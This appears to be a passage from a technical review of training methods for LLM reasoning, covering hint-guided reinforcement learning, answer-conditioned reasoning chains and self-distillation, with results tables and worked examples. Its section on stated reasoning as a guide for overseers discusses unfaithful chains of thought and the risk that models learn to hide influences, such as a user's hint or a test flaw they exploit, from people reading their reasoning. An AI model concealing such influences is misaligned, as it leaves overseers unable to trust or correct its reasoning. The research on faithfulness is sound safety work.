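A large shift is not always bad, because the identity measures distance from the reasoner's own correct traces, whatever their quality. If the reasoner's rare unaided successes are mostly lucky guesses, a hint that leads it to a sound derivation will produce a large shift. Any hint that teaches a new method will also produce one.

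### What the bound guarantees

Because a KL divergence is never negative, the identity gives a lower bound on the success rate without the hint:

p ≥ p_h × e^−ρ̄

In the example, the bound guarantees only that p is at least 0.5 × e^−20, or about one in a billion. The true value is a million times larger. In general, the right side of the bound equals p × e^−shift, so the bound underestimates p by a factor of e^shift.

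Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) prove a companion equality in *Off-Context GRPO*. The average of e^−ρ(τ) over correct hinted traces is exactly p / p_h, because each trace's probability with the hint cancels, leaving the total probability of success without the hint, divided by p_h. In the example this average is 0.002. That value and the example's average reliance could both arise if one correct hinted trace in 500 had no reliance and the other 499 had about 20 nats each. The average reliance would then mostly reflect the 499, even though the reasoner would almost never write them without the hint and nearly all of its unaided success would come from the one trace with no reliance.

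Xia and colleagues call the inequality a transfer bound and conclude that lower reliance gives a stronger guarantee of transfer to the problem without its hint. But p and p_h both describe the reasoner before the update, and the proof doesn't involve any change to its parameters. Reinforcing a trace in one prompt plausibly helps more in another prompt where the trace is already fairly probable, but this is an assumption about how neural networks generalize that only experiments can support.

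The bound also shows that a hint cannot make a truly hard problem solvable while keeping total reliance low. If a hint raises the success rate to one half and the average reliance is only 1 nat, then p is at least 18%, and eight failures in a row were bad luck. An empty hint has zero reliance and satisfies the bound with equality, but it does not help, so HiLL's reward cannot consist of reliance alone.

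### The hint writer's reward

A valid hint earns

R = s(p̂_h; 8) × e^(−max(ρ̂, 0) / T)

Here p̂_h is the share of the eight hinted rollouts that succeed, and s is the chance of a mixed group at that success rate, which is highest when the rate is one half. The exponential is the *transfer weight*, where ρ̂ is the average reliance of the correct traces on the hint *per token*, and T is a constant called a temperature, unrelated to the sampling temperature. Calculating ρ̂ requires no new text, because the reasoner only scores each correct trace once with the hint and once without it.

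Dividing by length greatly changes the size of the penalty. The table shows traces of 1,000 tokens with T = 0.3, the value used in the main experiments.

| Total reliance | Reliance per token | Transfer weight | e^−ρ̄, as in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 nats | 0.006 | 0.98 | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| 20 nats | 0.02 | 0.94 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50 nats | 0.05 | 0.85 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 300 nats | 0.3 | 0.37 | 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ |

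Without dividing by the number of tokens, the reward for almost any hint on a long problem would be practically zero, and a long solution would score lower than a short one regardless of quality. But the bound does not cover the per-token version, so the theory motivates the reward without justifying it. The division also creates a loophole. Because 20 nats spread over 2,000 tokens count half as much as over 1,000, a solution can seem to depend less on a hint just because the hint made the reasoner write more.

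The transfer weight still affects which hint scores higher. A hint that leads to one success in eight has an s of 0.66, compared with 0.99 for one that leads to four. With T = 0.3, the first hint scores higher only if the reliance of its correct traces is at least 0.12 nats per token lower, or about 120 nats over 1,000 tokens.

Xia and colleagues tried three values of T with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Lower values, which penalize reliance on the hint more strongly, led to traces that were more probable without the hint, but the hints rescued fewer of the failed groups. All three values gave better accuracy than leaving out the transfer weight.

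Some reliance on the hint comes from a solution's wording rather than its reasoning. SAGE introduces its hints with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you", and Xia and colleagues noticed that this made the reasoner write openings such as "Given the hint", which are very improbable without a hint. HiLL therefore places the hint directly after the problem with no introduction.

### Results and cost

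Xia and colleagues trained two reasoners on the same 15,000 mathematics problems as SAGE. The table shows average accuracy without hints on six mathematics benchmarks and on two broader ones, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is a collection of difficult questions from many academic subjects.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B, broader | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, broader |
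|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.9% | 33.1% | 41.1% | 47.4% |
| SAGE | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42.3% | 48.6% |
| HiLL without transfer weight | 23.7% | 34.5% | 42.7% | 49.2% |
| HiLL | 24.6% | 35.3% | 44.2% | 51.0% |

In mathematics, HiLL without the transfer weight did about as well as SAGE. Adding the weight raised scores by 0.9 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen2.5, which accounts for all of HiLL's lead over SAGE with Llama and most of it with Qwen2.5. Reliance on hints also rose steadily during training without the weight but stayed low with it.

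This is the best evidence that penalizing reliance helps, but it doesn't show that lower reliance caused the gain. The weight also made the hints shorter, with fewer mathematical expressions. Shorter hints leave the reasoner more to work out, which might be enough to explain the gain. Rewarding the hint writer only for brevity would help test this.

HiLL scored 2.7 and 3.1 points higher than GRPO, but its average training step took 3.8 times as long for Llama and 2.6 times as long for Qwen2.5, which less often fails every attempt in a group. For Qwen2.5, HiLL was therefore only slightly slower than SAGE. In the time HiLL needed for Llama, GRPO could have generated roughly 30 rollouts per problem instead of eight, but the experiments did not test this.

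Small differences are also hard to trust because Xia and colleagues, like Liao and colleagues, chose the best of ten checkpoints by accuracy on the test benchmarks. They took the scores for GRPO and SAGE from Liao and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning those methods. HiLL's public code reuses SAGE's training data and evaluation code, though, which makes the borrowed scores more comparable.

HiLL may also benefit from a better hint writer. SAGE's hints come from the model being trained, whereas HiLL's come from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which initially scored far higher than both reasoners on the same six benchmarks.

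Two groups with competing methods have since run HiLL. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, trained four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and measured pass@8 on four sets of competition problems. HiLL's average was 1.9 to 3.8 points above GRPO's and 1.0 to 1.9 points above SAGE's. Training with HiLL took about twice as long as with GRPO.

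*Teach to Learn*, the paper that introduced HATCH, used a stricter procedure and found smaller gains in average accuracy across nine mathematics benchmarks. It chose checkpoints on a separate set of 200 problems and averaged three runs.

| Model | GRPO | QuestA | HiLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 5.4% | 6.1% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.4% | 37.0% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.6% | 49.1% | 49.4% |

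The standard deviation of scores between runs was up to 0.8 points, so only the gain on Qwen3-8B is clearly larger than the noise. QuestA, a much simpler method that puts part of the reference solution in the prompt and reduces it during training, did about as well as HiLL. But in runs by Le and colleagues, who always showed the first half of the solution, QuestA scored below GRPO on two of the four models. Both papers present methods that outperform HiLL, so the researchers had no reason to exaggerate HiLL's lead over GRPO.

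*Teach to Learn* also supports training the hint writer. With Qwen3-8B, HATCH's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 50.2% when the current model still wrote the hints but was not trained to write them. Fixed hints from a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave 48.8%.

### Hints that reveal the answer

Xia and colleagues give two examples of how the transfer weight changes the hints. In one, a segment of length 1 slides along the x-axis, a line joins each end to a fixed point, and the task is to find the curve traced by the lines' intersection. The hint writer trained with the transfer weight used 18 words to suggest expressing the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminating the parameter, and one rollout in eight succeeded. The one trained without the weight used 108 words to set up coordinates and explain which equations to write, and three rollouts in eight succeeded.

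The other example is less flattering. A trapezoid has parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14, and the task is to find the shorter diagonal. Moving one of the slanted sides until it meets the other makes a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10. The cosine of the angle between the sides of 14 and 12 is

(14² + 12² − 10²) / (2 × 14 × 12) = 5/7

The square of the diagonal is therefore 14² + 33² − 2 × 14 × 33 × 5/7 = 625, and the answer is 25.

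The hint from the version with the transfer weight mentions a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10, and adds that the angle will give "a result just above 25". It contains an intermediate result, the side of 12, and nearly states the answer. HiLL should have rejected it for either reason, but the reasoner still received it. The longer hint from the version without the weight explains how to construct the triangle and which theorem to use, which is arguably the better lesson.

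In this case the leak may have done little harm, since only one of the eight rollouts reached the right answer. But the reward is poorly suited to detecting such leaks. Suppose a leaked number raises the probability of the final answer from 1% to 90% and changes nothing else. This adds 4.5 nats of reliance, which over a 1,000-token trace lowers the transfer weight by only 1.5%.

Using total reliance would not solve the problem. If the reasoner writes the same vague argument with or without the hint, and the leak only helps it end on the right number, the shift is zero and reliance is at its minimum. As with exact sampling from the posterior, the reasoning can fit perfectly and still be unsound.

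### Gains that disappear with the hint

Other experiments confirm that success with a hint is a poor guide to success without one. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* compares two training methods. Its own method guides the model only after failure, then trains it to reproduce the accepted solutions without guidance. The other method always shows the model a full rationale. On the benchmark MMMath, the model that always saw a rationale scored 95.2% when tested with rationales and 33.6% without them, while the model trained with the paper's own method scored 93.8% with rationales and 38.4% without.

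*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) trained a model with hints describing how to set up each physics problem, and gradually removed them during training. Rollouts with the hint did better early on, but the final model's average score was only 0.009 higher than a model trained without hints, well within the margin of error. On the problems the hint had made solvable, correct solutions written with it established 62 of 68 disputed points about the setup, while solutions written without it late in training established 12 of 57.

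Brief, conceptual hints of the kind HiLL favors can have the same weakness. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) trained models on programming problems with GRPO, adding either pseudocode or just the name of the key idea as a hint. The model given the name reached about 60% success on the training problems after 60 steps, compared with 170 for plain GRPO. At that success rate, both hinted models did about as well as the plain GRPO model on close variants of the problems but worse on the most distant ones.

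HiLL addresses this risk by choosing better hints, whereas OC-GRPO, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, changes the update. It puts only the problem in the training prompt and gives less credit to successes that relied heavily on guidance. The theory weights whole traces by e^−ρ(τ), but the training algorithm corrects each token separately, as Beacon does. Agrawal and colleagues gave prefixes of reference solutions to Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and measured average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

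| Method | 7B | 3B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.8% | 23.5% | 17.6% |
| BREAD | 29.5% | 22.7% | 17.5% |
| PrefixRL | 28.4% | 23.4% | 16.4% |
| POPE | 30.3% | 24.0% | 17.9% |
| OC-GRPO | 31.7% | 25.2% | 19.4% |

All the methods that keep the prefix during the update beat GRPO on the 7B model, but on the smaller models only POPE did. Agrawal and colleagues infer that small models are less able to carry over what they learn with guidance. Their results for the two smaller models come from single runs, and they used their own versions of BREAD, PrefixRL and POPE. On the hard training problems, the 3B model solved 6.1% in one attempt after POPE but only 1.3% after OC-GRPO, presumably because the correction discounts most of what the model learns from successes that depended on the prefix.

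Le and colleagues try to keep the hint's effect when the model is in use. Their method, ASH, trains a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to the network's internal activations at its middle layer. Training adjusts the vector so that, when the model is given only the problem, responses written with a hint become more probable relative to those written without one. ASH then adds the same vector for every new problem.

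On the training problems, removing the hint lowered the pass@8 of ASH's two Qwen models by 21.3 and 8.1 points, and adding the vector restored 11.1 and 4.5. On the competition problems, ASH scored about 2 points higher than HiLL on all four models with the vector and about 2 points lower without it. A single vector cannot contain the key idea for each problem, so part of a hint's benefit seems to be a general change in how the model works. But hinted responses are also correct more often, so some of the gain may come from the vector favoring features of correct solutions.

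## Evidence that chains written with the answer in view can do harm

Training with a hint can leave a model no better at solving problems without one, and training on reasoning written with the answer in view can leave it much worse than before. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* by having one model write reasoning chains for the same problems with and without the answer.

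### The same problems with and without the answer

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model that already reasons at length, wrote the chains. For *blind* chains, the prompt contained only the problem and asked the model to derive the answer. For *leaked* chains, the prompt also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The model wrote two chains of each kind per problem, and Lee and colleagues kept the first of each kind that ended in the correct answer. They used only the 935 problems that had a correct chain of each kind. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the blind chains and another on the leaked ones by SFT, with only the problem in the training prompt. The scores are averages of three training runs.

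| Benchmark | Blind chains | Leaked chains | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school math | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500, competition math | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Minerva, university science and math | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, harder competitions | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before training, so training on the blind chains left its score almost unchanged, while training on the leaked chains damaged an ability it already had. Training took only about 20 updates (one pass through 935 chains in batches of 48), which suggests that it disrupted the model's usual behavior more than its knowledge.

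The leaked chains were shorter, with a median of 18,200 characters compared with 24,700 for the blind chains. To check whether this caused the loss, Lee and colleagues cut each blind chain to the length of its leaked counterpart and kept the correct answer at the end. Training on the shortened chains gave 95.0%, so length was not the cause.

The model trained on leaked chains gave no usable answer within 32,768 tokens on 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the other model. On problems where both gave an answer, it was 9.5 points less accurate. It also wrote longer chains in the test than the other model, although it had trained on shorter ones.

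The loss extends to programming. Training on chains that Qwen3-8B wrote while seeing a reference program gave 58.8% on MBPP+, compared with 68.3% for chains written without seeing one, even though all the programs in both sets passed their tests. Lee and colleagues found no clear loss on two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU, which they attribute to such questions needing little derivation. That explanation is doubtful for GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level questions often take several steps. The multiple-choice format may hide some of the damage, because a model can pick the right option without a full derivation.

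How the model is instructed to use the answer matters more than whether it sees the answer. An instruction to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end gave 90.7% accuracy on MATH-500, which recovers nearly three quarters of the loss. Two neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%. These two runs used slightly different training software, and a run with the same software on chains written without the answer scored 96.2%, so seeing the answer may lower accuracy by about 2 points.

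### Chains that state the answer early

Lee and colleagues suspected that the harm came from chains that state the answer and then justify it. They split the 935 leaked chains into 438 that mention the correct answer in the first fifth of the reasoning and 497 that do not. They trained a model on each group, and two more models on the blind chains for the same problems.

| Problems | Leaked chains | Matched blind chains | Loss in points |
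|---|---|---|---|
| 438 with an early answer in the leaked chain | 64.2% | 94.0% | 29.8 |
| The other 497 | 86.2% | 94.8% | 8.6 |

The early group lost about 3.5 times as much as the other group, but this ratio comes from a single run. Two more runs on the leaked chains gave 71.8% and 66.0% for the early group, and 85.0% and 84.0% for the other. Compared with the same blind scores, the average of all three runs is 26.7 points lower for the early group and 9.7 points lower for the other, a ratio of about 2.7.

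Discarding the early chains recovers only about two fifths of the loss. The remaining 497 gave an average of 85.1%, compared with 78.9% for all 935 leaked chains and 95.1% for blind ones. Lee and colleagues got a larger gain by removing the line that first states the answer from each of the 438 early chains. That line is typically about 1.4% of the text, and removing it raised accuracy from 64.2% to 88.8%. This result also appears to come from a single run.

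An early mention of the answer is not harmful in itself. Of the blind chains for the 438 problems, 48.9% also mention the answer in the first fifth, and training on that set gave 94.0%. A small number such as 2 may appear early by coincidence, or the model may find the answer quickly and spend the rest of the chain checking it. The harmful chains probably differ because they state the answer before giving any reason for it, which can't be detected from the answer's position alone.

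### A warning sign before training

How early a chain mentions the answer is still useful for comparing models. Qwen3-8B mentioned the answer early in 47.4% of its leaked chains and 26.6% of its blind ones, an increase of 20.8 percentage points. A developer can calculate this increase from a sample of chains and the known answers, without training anything. Lee and colleagues calculated it for eight reasoning models, then trained each model on its own chains.

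| Model | Increase in early answers, points | MATH-500, untrained | Blind chains | Leaked chains | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 64.8% | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6% | 89.6% | 59.8% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4% | 92.2% | 74.6% | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 12.2 |
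| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6% | 89.7% | 82.4% | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2% | 92.2% | 83.4% | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8% | 65.8% | 64.6% | 1.2 |

The correlation between the increase and the loss is 0.96, though with eight models the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99. Lee and colleagues recorded predictions for four of the models before evaluating the trained versions, and those predictions were off by 0.2 to 5.4 points. Only the results for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B are averages of three runs, and the other six are from single runs.

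A ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, had the largest increase, at 45.5 points. Lee and colleagues excluded it because it scored below 5% after training on either kind of chain, which made the difference meaningless. The sign also doesn't indicate when all self-training is harmful, as it was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which lost 12 points even with blind chains.

### Three measures of dependence on the answer

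A trace can depend on the answer without stating it early. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* proposes three measures of this dependence, which it calls *anchoring*.

*Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's content words that also appear in the trace. It excludes words from the question and gives rare words more weight.

*Trajectory anchoring* is the average amount by which seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token. Writing H for the entropy of the model's prediction, x for the question, y for the answer and r for the trace,

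trajectory anchoring = average over t of [H(next token | x, r₁…r_t) − H(next token | x, y, r₁…r_t)]

Trajectory anchoring resembles hint reliance per token, but it compares uncertainty instead of the probabilities of the tokens written. If the answer makes the model switch from "sine" to "cosine" with equal confidence, trajectory anchoring is zero at that position, while hint reliance can be large.

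*Probabilistic anchoring* is the share of the answer's surprisal that the trace removes. If the answer averages 2 nats per token given the question alone and 0.5 nats after the trace, the score is 0.75. A sound derivation should also score high, because it makes its answer predictable, and ExPO selects for this property. The score is a better sign of copying in this paper's data, where the "answer" is a complete reply to a chatbot user, because a trace that makes every word of a long reply predictable has probably copied from it.

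The paper used these measures to compare the obvious remedy, telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end, with a neutral prompt and with its own method, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning (SSR). In SSR, the model first writes an outline that gives each step a label, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and a purpose, such as "calculate the ratio", but no result. It then writes the full trace from the outline, with the answer still in its prompt. Lower scores mean less dependence.

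| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| SSR | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the visible overlap but increased the answer's influence on which tokens the model chose. The paper compares this to people who try not to think of a white bear and therefore keep thinking of one. The scores show the increase but do not test that explanation.

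To test whether lower anchoring helps a student, the researchers took 100,000 requests from users of LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots. Qwen3-Max wrote the answers, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct wrote traces leading to them. Another variant, SSR-D, uses a writer fine-tuned to follow the outline format and also trains the student to produce outlines. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on open-ended requests (ArenaHard), conversations with several turns (MultiChallenge) and competition mathematics.

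| Training traces | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.0 |
| Neutral | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| SSR | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| SSR-D | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The paper presents the fall on AIME from 70.0 to 33.3 as striking evidence that rationalized traces teach harmful reasoning, but some or most of the fall could come from fine-tuning a reasoning model on unrelated text by a different writer. The training data contained little competition mathematics, and no model in this comparison was trained on traces written without the answer.

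A smaller experiment with 16,000 requests did include ordinary traces from Qwen3-Max-Preview. On ArenaHard, these gave a score of 45.2, compared with 44.0 for neutral answer-guided traces, 48.2 for SSR and 55.1 for SSR-D. Seeing the answer lowered the score by about one point on these open-ended requests, but using outlines as well raised it above the score for ordinary traces.

### Asking a model to write as if it did not know

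A forecasting study gives reason to doubt that models can follow instructions like RAVR's, which ask them to write as if they had not seen the answer. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes of 201 questions were known before any of the models' training data ended, and the outcomes of the other 276 became known only afterwards. The researchers instructed the models to use only knowledge available before January 1, 2023.

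The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in the models' forecasting accuracy between the two groups. Human forecasters did about equally well on both groups, so the older questions were not simply easier. A comparison between models supports this. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier.

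Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not stop the forecasts from benefiting from knowledge of later events, even though more than 98% of the traces contained no reference to those events. The three models trained for reasoning mentioned later events slightly less often in their traces than the other six did, but had a larger remaining gap.

Applying this to rationalization requires an inference, because the forecasting models had learned the outcomes in training, whereas a rationalizing model is given the answer in its prompt and is supposed to reach it. In both cases, though, a trace can probably depend on the answer without showing visible signs of it. A judge model that checks for such signs, as GPT-5 did for RAVR, can therefore miss the dependence. Instructions about how to use the answer may still be worth including, since the instruction to first derive the solution recovered most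 of the loss in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

### Why STaR and ExPO could still help

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments use different baselines. Training on leaked chains raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 79.6% to 82.4% on MATH-500, but training on blind chains raised it to 89.7%. Without the second result, the first would look like a success for rationalization. STaR and ExPO improved on models that had learned little or nothing from the hard problems, and a model that never solves a problem produces no correct blind chains to compare with.

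This suggests that rationalization might be safe if developers used it only for failed problems, as STaR does. Lee and colleagues tested this by adding answer-guided chains for failed problems to a set of correct blind chains. The restriction reduced the damage, but accuracy on MATH-500 was still lower with the added chains. Qwen3-8B scored 91.2% with them and 95.2% without, in what appears to be one run. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 90.7% and 92.2%, averaged over two runs. Answer-guided chains made up 45.8% of the training set for Qwen3-8B and 27.6% for the DeepSeek model, compared with about a tenth of STaR's training problems on CommonsenseQA.

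Learners are not protected by writing their own chains either. Qwen3-8B lost 16.2 points when trained on its own leaked chains, 14.8 on Llama-Nemotron's and 10.2 on GLM-Z1's. When Qwen3-1.7B trained on Qwen3-8B's chains, it lost an average of 6.9 points over three runs, but the individual losses were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0.

Chains may work better when the model that writes them is trained to imitate the learner. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) started with Qwen3-0.6B after GRPO had stopped improving it. Korman trained a copy of the model, with the answer in its prompt, to reproduce the original's chains, favoring those that had led to correct answers. The copy then wrote one chain for each new problem. Korman kept a chain only if the original model, given the problem and the chain but not the answer, then answered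 correctly. The task was Countdown, in which the model combines four numbers to make a target. The table covers problems that the original solved in at most a quarter of its attempts.

| Further training | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 64% |
| SFT on its own correct chains | 13% | 75% |
| SFT on answer-guided chains | 19% | 85% |
| More GRPO | 23% | 79% |

These chains come from an approximation to the posterior, so they should fit the learner better than chains produced by prompting for a justification. Countdown is also unusually favorable because the answer is the full arithmetic expression, which contains most of the solution. On GSM8K, answer-guided chains raised pass@1 on hard problems from 7% to 15% but lowered it across all problems from 82% to 76%, compared with 81% for the model's own correct chains. Accuracy therefore fell here too on problems that the model could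 already solve.

The length of the chains may also matter. Korman's had at most 600 tokens and STaR's were a few sentences, while Lee and colleagues' ran to thousands of tokens. A long chain normally records a search, which a model that knows the answer does not need to do. A short rationale contains less search, so knowing the answer removes less from it. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because Mendes and colleagues saw harm with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write such long chains. None of these experiments varies the length of answer-guided chains while keeping the model and the problems the same.

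SFT alone does not explain the harm, since STaR and Korman's method also use it. Reinforcement learning, as in ExP-GRPO, might limit the damage by penalizing chains that reach a wrong answer or never finish. Adding reinforcement learning after Lee and colleagues' fine-tuning would test this directly, but they did not do so.

The kind of task probably matters more. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, the model Lee and colleagues used, to answer questions by connecting facts from supplied documents. On MuSiQue, the source of the training questions, the model scored 51.0% after STaR-style training, compared with 42.6% after training on its own correct traces. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of such questions, the scores were 61.3% and 52.1%. In these tasks, the model can use the answer to identify which supplied facts to connect, so it can write a valid argument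 without a long search.

The MuSiQue result needs some caution because training on answers alone gave 56.2%, so part of what the model learned was how to answer this kind of question. The gain also did not extend to QuALITY, a test of reading long documents, where STaR-style training scored 58.7% and the model's own traces 62.7%. The clearest support for using the answer comes from Li, Shi and colleagues' own method, in which a stronger model repairs the student's failed drafts with the answer and documents in view. Without these repairs, accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 68.6% to 62.6%.

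Rationalization is thus most likely to help when the model has much to learn, the answer reveals most of the steps needed to reach it, and the prompt does not push the model to justify the answer from the start. A strong reasoning model that trains on mathematics it can already solve would gain little and could lose a search method that works.

### Stated reasoning as a guide for overseers

People who supervise AI systems read a model's reasoning to find out how it reached an answer. This works only if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. A rationalized chain is unfaithful by design, since the answer came first. That alone does not show whether training on such chains makes a model's later reasoning less faithful.

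The most direct evidence is that the model trained on leaked chains also tends to answer early. On 387 MATH-500 problems that the untrained model and both trained versions solved, the version trained on leaked chains stated its answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 45.2% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the version trained on blind chains and 37.1% for the untrained model. The leaked version's rate was higher in all three training runs. However, the leaked version writes longer chains, so the first fifth of its reasoning contains more text. When Lee and colleagues counted characters from the start instead, the gap shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points. A model can also state a tentative answer early and then genuinely check it, so where the answer first appears does not establish what caused the final answer.

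In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) use a more suitable test. They cut the reasoning off at each token and measure how probable the model's final answer already is. If it is almost as probable near the start as at the end, most of the reasoning made no difference. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle-like tasks by reinforcement learning with rewards based only on the answer, and the reasoning became less important on 19 of them. On eight tasks where its importance was close to zero, they fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning on reasoning that o3-mini had written as if teaching a student. With 64 of these examples, the importance score after reinforcement learning was about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without them.

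This experiment does not compare chains written with and without the answer, but it shows that answer-based reinforcement learning can itself weaken the link between reasoning and answer, and that fine-tuning on clear explanations can strengthen it. Applying the same test to Lee and colleagues' two trained models would address the question directly, and their published chains and training settings make this feasible. Comparisons of released models are less useful because the models differ in many parts of their training. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites one such comparison, an evaluation of 12 open models in which training method predicted faithfulness better than size did. Even among models with the same base, the effects of SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation are hard to separate, as *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) acknowledges.

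Two further risks are inferences. The first is that a model may learn to cite help it does not have. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), a model wrote medical answers with the grading criteria in its prompt, and 70–73% of its reasoning traces mentioned them. A student that imitates these traces without the criteria could learn to describe checking its answers against criteria it never received. The researchers excluded the reasoning tokens from training, which also improved scores.

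The second risk comes from removing such mentions. A trace that follows the answer without mentioning it hides an influence on the reasoning. Training on many such traces might teach a model to hide other influences too, such as a user's hint or a flaw it exploits in a test. Lee and colleagues don't test for this, and neither does the work on anchoring.

Developers can also train for faithfulness directly. Yu and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that affects the answer, and the reasoning came to affect it more, with little change in accuracy. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trains models so that information about the answer must pass through the reasoning, which made shortcuts more visible in arithmetic with hints and in code repair with exploitable tests. *CASE* (2026) fine-tunes models on altered chains to make the answer depend more on the written reasoning and less on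 shortcuts from the question.

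## Self-distillation: showing the solution to the scorer and not to the writer

Most of the methods so far put the help in the model's context while it writes. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the model writes a trace from the problem alone, and a copy of the model with the solution in its prompt scores each token. The trace is on-policy because the sampling prompt and the training prompt are the same.

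The scorer processes the problem, the solution and the finished trace in one pass, without generating any text, and assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position. Training then moves the writer's probabilities towards the scorer's. Training one model to match another's predictions is called *distillation*. In papers on the subject, the scorer is called the teacher and the writer is called the student.

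### The loss, token by token

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, call their version OPSD (On-Policy Self-Distillation). Let x be the problem, s a reference solution and τ a trace that the current model π writes from x alone. The scorer π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. OPSD minimizes

loss = average over τ of (1/|τ|) × Σₙ KL(π₀(· | x, s, τ_<n) ‖ π(· | x, τ_<n))

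where τ_<n is the part of the trace before token n. The gradient passes only through the writer.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with Qwen3-8B. The task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model's code contains `range(1, n + 1)`. The scorer then receives the comment "Don't include n." Its probabilities barely change for most of the code but fall at the mistake.

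Suppose that after `range(1, n` the writer gives 90% to the plus sign, 8% to a closing bracket and 2% to everything else, while the scorer gives 10%, 88% and 2%. The divergence at this position is

0.10 × log(0.10/0.90) + 0.88 × log(0.88/0.08) = 1.9 nats

A training step lowers the probability of the plus sign and raises that of the bracket, the correct token. Where the two distributions agree, the divergence is zero and nothing changes.

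A cheaper version looks only at the token the model actually wrote and gives it the score

Aₙ = log π₀(τₙ | x, s, τ_<n) − log π(τₙ | x, τ_<n)

For the plus sign, the score is log(0.10/0.90), or −2.2. Before the first update, the scores of all the tokens in a trace add up to its hint reliance, with the solution as the hint. HiLL tries to keep this sum low in traces written with a hint, while self-distillation uses it as the reward for traces written without one.

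GRPO gives all the tokens of a rollout the same advantage. Self-distillation scores each token separately, even when the whole group fails. In theory these scores could be ideal. If the help were just the correct answer y, and the scorer followed Bayes' rule exactly, then

Aₙ = log p(y | x, τ_≤n) − log p(y | x, τ_<n)

A token that cut the chance of reaching the answer from 60% to 20% would score −1.1, and one that left that chance unchanged would score zero. But a model with the answer in its prompt only approximates the posterior, and its errors become part of the training target.

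### Early results

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with worked solutions. In Qwen3's *thinking mode*, the model reasons at length in a separate block before it answers. This mode was off for the writer and on for the scorer, and that combination produced the largest divergence on mathematical words. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems, with thinking mode on.

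| Model | Untrained | SFT on the solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% |
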